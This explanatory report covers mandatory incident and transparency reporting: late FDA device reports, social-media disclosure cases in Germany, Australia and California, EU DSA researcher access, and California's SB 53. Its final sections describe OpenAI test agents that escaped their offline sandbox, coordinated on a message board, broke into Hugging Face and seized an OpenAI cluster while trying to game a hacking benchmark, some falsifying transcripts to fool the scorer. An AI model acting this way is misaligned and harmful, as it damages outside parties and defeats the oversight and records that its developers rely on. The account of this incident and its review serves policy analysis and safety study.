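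*1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late or with missing, invalid* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the share of late reports as 13.6%, and *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (HealthDay, 2025) gives the share that took more than 180 days as 9.1% of all reports. Late and undated reports together made up nearly 30% of the total, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The other shares in the table follow by subtraction.

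| When FDA received the report | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | Just over 70% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | About 16% |

About one in six device reports with usable dates was late, compared with about one in ten urgent drug reports, even though drug companies have only half as long to file. The comparison is rough because the drug study covered only serious and unexpected events, while most of the device reports were about malfunctions.

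The undated reports are in some ways more troubling than the late ones, because a manufacturer that misses the deadline and omits the date looks no worse than one that reported on time and made a clerical error. FDA could fix much of this with little effort. It could accept the report, to keep the information, and then require the manufacturer, which ought to know when it first heard about the event, to supply the date within a few days.

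Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. That is roughly 330,000 reports, so FDA could address half the problem by auditing three companies. These companies may not have been unusually careless, because a company that sells far more devices than its rivals will file more late reports even if it is just as punctual, and one broken computer system could delay many reports at once.

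An editorial published with the study calls for more active surveillance, in which regulators search data from ordinary medical visits instead of waiting for manufacturers to report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes the editorial as calling this essential to making devices safer. Medical records could reveal injuries that the manufacturer never heard about, but they would probably be less useful for near misses, such as when a stapler jams and the surgeon replaces it before the patient is harmed.

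## Facebook and X: reports and answers demanded by governments

Governments find it harder to specify what data they want from social media companies than from makers of surgical staplers, because a stapler that jams has plainly malfunctioned, while people disagree about which posts are hate speech or misinformation. Germany required platforms to count complaints about illegal posts, and Facebook gave it a count that covered only a fraction of them. Australia's online safety regulator sends companies lists of questions, and X, formerly Twitter, left some of them blank. California required companies to report how they define and handle several kinds of objectionable content, but X persuaded a court to block the most demanding part of the law.

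### Facebook's two complaint channels

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, came into force in October 2017. Large social networks had to give users a way to complain about illegal content and deal with the complaints within set deadlines. Every six months, they had to publish a report on how many complaints they received and how they handled them. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million for breaking these rules. In 2020, the office told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the reports had provided the first statistics on such complaints.

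Facebook users could flag a post with the ordinary reporting tool or fill in a separate form for content illegal under NetzDG. Facebook's report counted only complaints made through the separate form, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019).

The separate form was also harder to find. Facebook reported 1,048 complaints about illegal content for the second half of 2018, while YouTube and Twitter each reported well over 250,000 for the whole year, according to the newspaper The Hans India. If Facebook received complaints at the same pace all year, its total was less than 1% of either rival's.

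A count of complaints suffers from detection bias, as crash counts do. It mostly measures how easy the complaint form is to find, so a platform that makes complaining easy will look more dangerous than one that makes it hard.

In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its first report, which covered the first half of 2018. In a press release quoted by the German technology site Basic Thinking (2019), the regulator said the report gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content there was and how Facebook dealt with it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the regulator also found that Facebook had not properly explained how it organised its complaint handling, or shown whether it told complainants the reasons for its decisions.

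Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law and that the law was unclear. This defence was partly valid. Someone who flags a post with the ordinary tool may only find it rude, and rudeness is legal, so Facebook would have had to guess which of those complaints alleged a crime. But Facebook had designed both channels, and it could have avoided guessing by adding a question to the ordinary tool about whether the user thought the post was illegal.

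Honda's missing injury claims came from a similar choice about which records to count, but they stayed hidden for eleven years because only NHTSA received Honda's reports. Facebook published its figures alongside its rivals', so anyone could see that something was wrong. But outsiders could not work out how many complaints were missing, because that depended on what users of the ordinary tool had meant.

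Facebook's EUR 2 million fine was 4% of the maximum. It was not yet final in August 2019 because Facebook had announced that it would object, according to CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019). The regulator lacked the power to order a company to fix a defect. A later bill in the Bundestag described this gap and was meant to make the reports more informative and easier to compare. Germany has since repealed most of the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) because the EU's Digital Services Act regulates the same matters.

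### X's blank answers in Australia

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a minister sets basic safety expectations for online services, and the eSafety Commissioner can require a company, by notice, to report how far it has met them. The commissioner can choose exactly what information to ask for, and the company must answer in the form the notice specifies, as far as it can.

On 22 February 2023 Australia's eSafety commissioner sent Twitter 31 questions about child sexual exploitation and abuse on its platform, with answers due by 29 March. Most of the questions called for a yes, a no or a number, followed by an explanation. Twitter replied on the last day. Eight days later the commissioner listed what was missing, and Twitter supplied more on 5 May. *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026) sets out these dates and the questions at issue. The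 company eventually admitted that it could have said more by the deadline on 14 of the 31 questions. It had left five items blank and answered others only in part.

Later in 2023 the commissioner imposed a penalty of A$610,500, about US$437,000. Elon Musk had bought Twitter in 2022, and on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the answers were due, the company had merged into another, X Corp, and ceased to exist. X argued that the notice bound only Twitter, and that the duty to answer had ended with the merger.

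This argument is hard to reconcile with X's conduct, since X had answered the notice after the merger. If the argument had succeeded, any company could have escaped a demand for information by merging into a new company under the same owner. Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected it in October 2024, according to the news agency AAP, and the full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025.

The commissioner had meanwhile brought a separate case to recover a penalty. X settled it in May 2026 by admitting the breach, which the commissioner's lawyer said had lasted 38 days, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit*. The court ordered X to pay A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, and A$100,000 towards the commissioner's legal costs. It gave X some credit because the breach was short, the notice was the first of its kind Twitter had received,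 and the answers had taken considerable work.

Wheelahan wrote that a penalty near the maximum would be a real deterrent to a company of X's size, and "not simply a cost of doing business". This is hard to believe of a company that Musk had bought for US$44 billion. Fighting the case cost X A$139,500 more than paying the original penalty would have, plus its own lawyers' fees, and delayed the final outcome until more than three years after the notice. A penalty of this size probably influences X through publicity, if at all.

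The questions made X's omissions obvious. The commissioner took eight days to find the gaps in X's answers, whereas the German regulator fined Facebook about a year after the company published its report. But a blank answer is much easier for a regulator to spot than a false one. X admitted only to leaving things out, and the case did not test whether the answers it gave were accurate.

The court kept X's answers confidential because they describe how X detects abuse material, and offenders could use that information to evade detection. This is a better reason for secrecy than Tesla's reason for hiding whole crash narratives, since the people who would gain from disclosure are criminals. But it means only the commissioner's staff can compare X's answers with other evidence.

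The phrase "to the extent that it is capable" could also cause problems in a contested case. Only the company fully knows what its databases can produce, and Wheelahan noted that this question could have led to extensive argument if X had not admitted the breach. A regulator would be in a stronger position if a company had to explain why it could not answer each question it left blank.

X and the commissioner also disputed which of Australia's online safety standards apply to the platform. This led to another judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, in August 2026.

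### California's demand for definitions

California took a different approach in Assembly Bill 587, which became law in September 2022. It applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. They had to publish their terms of service and send the state's attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether the company's terms defined each of these categories, and if so, how:

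- hate speech or racism
- extremism or radicalization
- disinformation or misinformation
- harassment
- foreign political interference
- distribution of controlled substances, which the legislature added in 2023

The company then had to describe its policies on each category and give statistics, including how many posts it had flagged, how many it had removed or demoted, how many people had seen those posts before it acted, and how often users had appealed successfully. A company that omitted or misrepresented material information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

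X sued in September 2023, arguing that the reports violated its right to free speech. The trial judge disagreed because the law required only facts about a company's existing policies and did not force it to adopt any of the categories. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed his decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It ordered him to block the parts of the law that concerned the categories while the case continued.

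California settled, and the trial court entered a final judgment on 4 March 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out*. The state gave up its demand for the category reports. Companies must still publish their terms of service, and the surviving provisions cover matters such as how companies respond when users report a violation, according to Courthouse News. The law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of the law, thinks even these provisions are unconstitutional. In his blog post *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, he predicts that compliance staff will water down what they disclose and that nobody will benefit.

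### Why facts are easier to compel than opinions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts first decide what kind of speech a law demands, and that largely determines whether they uphold the law.

| What the law makes a company state | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Purely factual and uncontroversial information, as part of commercial speech | The requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome |
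| Other commercial speech | The requirement directly advances a substantial public interest (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Non-commercial speech on a subject the government has chosen | The requirement serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive method would do (strict scrutiny) |

Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts have extended the term to statements about the terms of a transaction, including safety warnings on products. Such warnings help buyers decide and don't require sellers to take a position on any significant issue. Laws that compel non-commercial speech seldom survive legal challenges, because the government can nearly always pursue its aim in a less restrictive way.

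The trial judge had put AB 587 in the first row of the table, but the Ninth Circuit moved it to the last. The appeal judges said the reports were not advertisements and companies had no economic reason to write them. More importantly, they thought a company could not define hate speech or misinformation without expressing an opinion, for example on whether slogans from campus protests were hate speech or posts about election fraud were misinformation. Even a company that chose not to define these terms would have to say so, and would then face criticism for it.

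California replied that the law only required transparency about a product. The court asked, "transparency into what?" It reasoned that if any fact that might interest a customer counted as commercial, a state could force a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations, because some users would like to know them.

The ruling is less convincing on statistics than on definitions. The number of posts X removed under its own harassment policy is a fact, and X could report it without defending the policy. The court blocked the requirement to report these counts too, because the law tied them to the contested categories. It objected that companies would have to recast their practices in the state's language. That objection is fair if a company's own rules use different categories, but much weaker if they use the same ones.

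The court suggested that California could instead have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories of content, without asking for definitions, or required a sample of removed posts without reasons for their removal. It added in a footnote that it was not saying these laws would be constitutional. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, reasonably questions how they can then count as alternatives. California had not argued that AB 587 could pass strict scrutiny, so the ruling gives little indication of how a law with better evidence behind it would fare.

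### Emissions, training data and AI incidents

The Ninth Circuit distinguished fact from opinion more clearly in its 9 November 2026 ruling on two California laws that require large companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Reuters, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court treated each kind of disclosure.

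| Disclosure | How the court treated it | Result for now |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial speech, intermediate scrutiny | California can require it |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others | Not commercial speech, strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| The company's assessment of its climate-related financial risks | Subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, strict scrutiny | Blocked |

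A company can measure its own past emissions, and the court accepted that investors have a substantial interest in accurate figures. To report other firms' emissions, a company would have to collect data from its suppliers or use industry averages, and the court doubted that either would be accurate enough. A risk assessment requires a company to predict future laws and lawsuits and to give its views on how the business should respond to climate change.

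In a related case, the same court had ruled against a California requirement that online services report on the risks they pose to children. It found that the requirement fell "well short" of passing strict scrutiny, according to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now testing the same limits by suing to block California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from and whether they include personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, in a decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

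The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's training data disclosure law stays in force in the meantime. xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak about how it builds its products, and that even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California says the summaries are facts that help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases come from, and that xAI has not named any trade secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

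The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation, supports such transparency laws on the grounds that AI companies control almost all the information about how their systems work. The legal publication Lawfare expects the ruling to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws, and warns that how these laws are drafted matters more than many legislators assume.

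None of these cases concerns incident reports, but they suggest which kinds of report a state can most safely require. A state could probably require a developer to report that its agent deleted a hospital's appointment list on 1 March, and that the developer found out on 20 March. These are past events involving the developer's own product, much like a company's own emissions. A state would have a weaker case for requiring the developer to estimate the chance that its next model will escape human control, because that is a prediction on a subject that experts dispute.

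Incidents at other companies that use the developer's model are a harder case, because the developer may need to get the facts from a customer. A similar problem arises with suppliers' emissions. A duty to pass on what customers have already reported would probably be easier to defend than a duty to estimate how many incidents customers have had.

The state would still have to persuade a court that incident reports are commercial speech. They are not advertisements, and a developer, like X, has little economic reason to write them. The emissions ruling helps the state because the court accepted that investors need emissions figures, which are not advertisements either. Investors and business customers also have reasons to care whether an AI agent deletes databases. But the state should bring evidence, because the court rejected California's other argument, that emissions reports would prevent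 misleading green advertising, when the record didn't support it.

Legislators can also protect the factual part of a law by separating it from any part that demands opinions. The Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to the trial court to decide whether the invalid part can be removed. If it can't, California will probably lose the valid part too.

### What the three kinds of request miss

A government that wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could copy one of three approaches used with social media companies. It could ask the developer for a count, as Germany did, ask it a specific question, as Australia does, or ask it to describe its own rules, as California did.

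| Request | What an unhelpful developer might send | How the government could notice |
|---|---|---|
| How many complaints did you receive about dangerous medical advice? | The 40 that came through a special form, without the 9,000 that came through the feedback button | Rivals report far more |
| On which days in March was your medical safety filter switched off? | Nothing, or only some of the dates | A blank is obvious, but missing dates are not |
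| How do you define dangerous medical advice, and what do you do about it? | Two pages about its commitment to safety | It probably couldn't, because almost any description answers the question |

The count is the easiest to compare across companies and over time, but only if every company counts the same thing. The specific question is harder to evade, but it covers only one company and one month, and as with any information demand, the regulator must already suspect something to ask it.

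Governments get the least data when they require open-ended descriptions. The German reports had to include general observations about a platform's efforts against criminal content, and Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2021) opened that part by saying the company aims to create "a safe and trusted platform". OpenAI's summary under the training-data law lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. Most of this was already fairly obvious. California's category reports would have been more useful because they included statistics, but each company would have supplied its own definitions, so a low count of hate speech might have reflected only a narrow definition.

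A regulator can get a better count by asking a more specific question. If Germany had required each platform to report the number of complaints received through every channel open to users, Facebook would have had to disclose how many came through its ordinary reporting tool. Some of those complaints would have been about legal posts, but the regulator could have asked for a random sample and estimated how many.

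## Outside access to platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

Germany, Australia and California all relied on social media companies to report on themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced most of the German law, also makes the largest platforms give outsiders access to their data. This applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

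Companies once gave researchers much of this access voluntarily. Twitter ran a free data interface for academics, and Meta owned CrowdTangle, a tool that thousands of civil society groups used to follow public posts. Twitter, now X, switched to paid plans in spring 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Researchers halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects between April and November 2023 because of X's change, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

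### What outsiders can ask for

| Route | Who can use it | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Researchers without commercial interests | Posts and other data that any user could see, in bulk | The platform |
| Vetted access, Article 40(4) | Researchers at research organisations | The platform's internal data | A national regulator |
| Advertising archive, Article 39 | Anyone | Each advertisement, who paid for it and whom it targeted, until a year after it last ran | Nobody, because it is public |
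| Information demand, Article 67 | The European Commission | Documents, data and answers | The Commission |

To get public data, researchers must disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and ask only for what their work requires, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). They must also be studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or people's health. The platform decides whether an applicant qualifies, so a company has some control over who studies it.

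Suppose a university team wants to know how often a video app recommends posts about self-harm to teenagers. Public data don't show what the app recommended to whom, so the team needs internal data. It has been able to request them since 29 October 2025, as the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) announced. The team applies through a central portal, described in CADE's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation on data access under Digital Services Act*, and must promise to publish its results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base checks the application. For Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request that specifies the data and how to provide them, for example in a secure computing environment.

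The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It must argue either that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Either way, it must propose another means of access, and the regulator has 15 days to rule. Allowing the first argument favours platforms that keep few records, just as the US crash rules favour carmakers whose cars transmit no data.

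Little is known about the first requests for internal data, and as of early December 2026, the numbers of applications and approvals did not appear to be public. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who had worked with regulators in an 18-month pilot, warned that significant barriers remained in practice.

The Commission's own powers are stronger. It can fine a platform up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover for an incomplete or misleading answer to an information demand, and up to 6% for breaking the Act's main rules. If the platform ignores the decision, the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Unlike NHTSA's fines, which are capped at a fixed total, these daily penalties can continue until the platform complies.

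### How X treated researchers

X's duty to share public data began on 28 August 2023. For the next ten weeks, it offered researchers only its commercial plans. The $100 plan allowed 10,000 posts a month, far too few for most studies of a platform with several hundred million posts a day. The next plan cost $5,000 a month. X later told the Commission that researchers could have requested free access through a general email address, but X had never told researchers about this option.

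On 12 October 2023 the Commission demanded information from X on several subjects, including researcher access. Four weeks later X put an application form online. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before 26 January 2024. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024.

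Many of the applications may have been poor, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that X was wrong. X also objected, fairly, that the Commission had analysed only four rejections in depth and had picked ones that looked particularly flawed. Those four cases can't show how often X rejected a good application. The other evidence against X is stronger. Its standard rejection email had no space for specific reasons and came from an address that nobody monitored. One applicant from outside the EU answered several rounds of questions over four months before X refused access because of the applicant's location. X had known the location from the start, and the Act doesn't restrict access on that basis.

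The application form also included questions about an organisation's board members, shareholders and indirect funding. Two researchers feared that X was working out who funded their field, a reasonable worry because X had recently sued some of its critics. Another researcher wrote a narrow proposal about election misinformation so that it would be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would not cover misinformation more broadly.

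According to Fabbri, successful applicants got access for six months, at about a tenth of the monthly volume that Twitter's academic programme had allowed. Collecting posts with their own software was a poor alternative because X's terms banned it, and one researcher told the Commission that university ethics boards were unlikely to approve a project that broke a platform's terms.

### What the advertising archives leave out

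X's archive was public, as the Act required, but it was very hard to use. A visitor had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period, and could not search by an advertisement's content. This made it nearly impossible to discover a campaign by an unknown advertiser. Each search also took 200 seconds, even if the report was empty, because the browser checked for a result 100 times at two-second intervals. Looking up one advertiser in all 27 EU countries, one after another, would take 90 minutes.

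The archive was also badly incomplete. A French research institute sampled advertisements that users in France had seen in 2023 and 2024 and found only 58% of them in the archive. The Commission's own research corroborated this. The missing advertisements probably came from accounts that had since been suspended or deleted, the accounts most likely to have belonged to scammers.

Regulators seldom had a direct estimate of completeness like this one in the earlier cases. The French institute needed neither X's permission nor confidential documents, because it could compile its own list of advertisements from what users saw. Fabbri notes that outsiders could in principle reproduce most of the Commission's findings against X.

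Meta's archive was easier to search. Reuters reported in late December 2025, from internal company documents, that regulators in Japan had been using it to look for scam advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The company then added the method to a set of tactics for use with regulators in other countries. Meta replied that it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the archive, and that fewer scams in the archive therefore meant fewer scams reaching users.

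Meta's reply is true but incomplete. Suppose Meta is running 10,000 scam advertisements, and a regulator's usual searches would find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes 900 of those 1,000, users see 9% fewer scams, but the regulator sees 90% fewer and may conclude that Meta has nearly solved the problem. A regulator could avoid this by changing its search terms often or, better, by collecting advertisements from volunteers' screens, as the French institute's comparison suggests.

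A related weakness of the DSA is that when a platform removes an advertisement as illegal or against its rules, the archive no longer shows the content or who was behind it. The archive must still record the removal and the reason. Hiding these details stops the archive from spreading scams, but it also deprives outsiders of the examples they would need to study how scammers work. Vetted researchers could ask the platform for those examples instead.

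### Fines, appeals and commitments

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Preliminary findings that both restrict researchers' access to public data |
| 5 December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Binding commitments on advertising transparency, without a fine |
| 16 February 2026 | X | Three court challenges to the fine |
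| 16 July 2026 | X | The Commission accepts X's plan to fix its archive and researcher access |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Binding commitments on users' complaints and appeals, without a fine |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding that it fails to protect users from scam advertisements |

The fine on X, the first under the DSA, consisted of €40 million for obstructing researchers, €35 million for the advertising archive and €45 million for selling "verified" checkmarks that misled users. The breaches had lasted at least 27 months, so the fine for obstructing researchers came to about €1.5 million a month. That is more than X could have earned by selling its $5,000 plan to all 143 early applicants, but a company that keeps researchers out is probably more concerned about what they might find than about the fees.

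The Commission addressed the fine to Elon Musk personally as well as to his companies. To calculate the maximum fine, it had asked for the turnover of all the businesses he controls, but X supplied the figure for only one holding company. X's refusal made little difference because the fine was far below any plausible maximum. Such a refusal could matter much more if the Commission wanted to impose a fine near the maximum.

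X's companies and Musk filed three separate challenges at the EU's General Court, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The parent company argues that the Commission read duties into Articles 39 and 40(12) that aren't there, and that it wrongly treated Musk and his companies as a single business (summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). The cases still appear to be pending. Amazon had earlier won a court order delaying its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the EU's highest court overturned that order (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

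X has agreed to give researchers free data, screen their applications faster, stop banning them from collecting public data themselves, and improve its archive. A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, particularly the arrangements for auditing it. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, almost three and a half years after its duties began. Some of the lost research can never be done, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

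The Commission suspects Facebook, Instagram and TikTok of using burdensome application procedures that often leave researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Meta denied breaking the Act. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with EU privacy law. More than a year later, the findings on researcher access at Meta were still unresolved (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). There also appeared to be no final decision on the TikTok findings.

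Meta's commitments of November 2026 concern a different part of the same case. Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content, and Meta promised to cut this to two, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Facebook's German complaint form had also been hard to find.

The Commission is fairly secretive about its own enforcement. It did not publish its decision on X, and the details of how X treated researchers became public only because a US House committee released the decision in January 2026.

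### Privacy, security and cost

X told the Commission that people posing as researchers might pass data to businesses or hostile governments, and that even public posts can be sensitive, for instance after a user deletes them. Such misuse happened in the 2010s, when an academic's app collected data on millions of Facebook users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

But X was selling the same public data to anyone who paid and accepted its terms. Researchers applying under the DSA had to disclose their funding and explain how they would protect the data, and X did not show that its paying customers faced similar checks. Its concern about deleted posts is more reasonable, but researchers could address it by removing names and account details before storing posts long term. They could then still study disinformation that has since been deleted.

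Privacy is a much stronger objection to sharing internal data than to sharing public data. A record of every video a teenager has watched reveals far more than anything the teenager posted. The safeguards are therefore stricter. A regulator must approve the project and can require researchers to work in a secure environment. A platform can still object on grounds of security or trade secrets, but the regulator quickly decides whether the objection holds.

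X also argued that researchers commonly pay for data and that grants exist to cover the cost, but other large platforms already gave qualified researchers free access. Reviewing applications takes some staff time, but not much. At X, three employees did it alongside other duties. If each of the 143 early applications had taken a full day to review, X would have needed about four people, which a platform with around 100 million users in the EU can surely afford.

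X's argument about legal uncertainty was stronger. The Commission did not adopt detailed rules on vetted access until July 2025, and some of the conditions for researchers are the same under both routes. That uncertainty might excuse some wrong decisions about who qualified, but not months of silence or unexplained rejections.

### What access could reveal about an AI service

Meta has had to assess the risks of its platforms every year and report on them to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's first four reports identified scam advertisements as a risk, and that risk barely changed from one report to the next. The Commission found that millions of these advertisements had been displayed billions of times in the EU. It drew on Meta's answers, public evidence from outsiders, and complaints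 sent by national regulators.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers. X's duties began four months after its designation, so OpenAI's should begin in December 2026 on the same timetable. The public-data route will probably yield little, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Vetted researchers could learn much more. For example, they could request a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and count how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, without relying on the number of user complaints or OpenAI's definition of dangerous advice.

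A sample would work well for finding common failures but badly for rare ones. If one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Vetted access also concerns risks from the service that the public uses, so it would probably not cover what OpenAI's unreleased models do during internal tests.

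## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and California's reporting law

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 happened in an internal OpenAI test, a kind of test that researchers probably can't study under the Digital Services Act. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards and intended each to work alone and offline. Although nobody had told them to, many reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California was the first US state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety incidents, but its officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this one.

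The agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), this is impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring software, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used a message board they had set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Much of this effort went into getting around a check that OpenAI's scoring software did not perform.

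### From the first signs to disclosure

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such access and some of the messages |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
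| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents are soon exchanging messages and reaching the internet again |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own networks and take control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
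| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish their reports |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, disclosing the breach two days after the alert. By then, Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs about eight weeks before the company's disclosure.

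The leaders of the July investigation didn't know about the message board. Their team closed a known security hole and rebuilt the damaged service, which unintentionally erased the agents' messages. The tests then resumed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Similarly, a Honda employee noticed the faulty date field three years before the company commissioned an audit.

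OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the incident. Their report runs to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models for the analysis, and they valued that use at roughly $400,000.

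OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of it. They looked at how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They agreed not to examine:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems
- how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how well OpenAI investigated, and what it planned to fix
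- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

The review covered a period that began about a month after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs, so it could not establish who knew what in May or why the tests continued. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. In the GM and Cruise cases, what employees knew and when was central to the penalties.

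OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the review. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. One of these exceptions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

Within these limits, the reviewers had very good evidence, better than any NHTSA has for car crashes. It included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

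But over 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified to test whether they could deceive the scoring software. The reviewers found only small, obvious falsifications, but could not rule out subtler ones. To read so much material in six days, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They acknowledged that the model might have misled them, though they saw no sign that it had.

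### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations of computing power, or have begun to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving such a model:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
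2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

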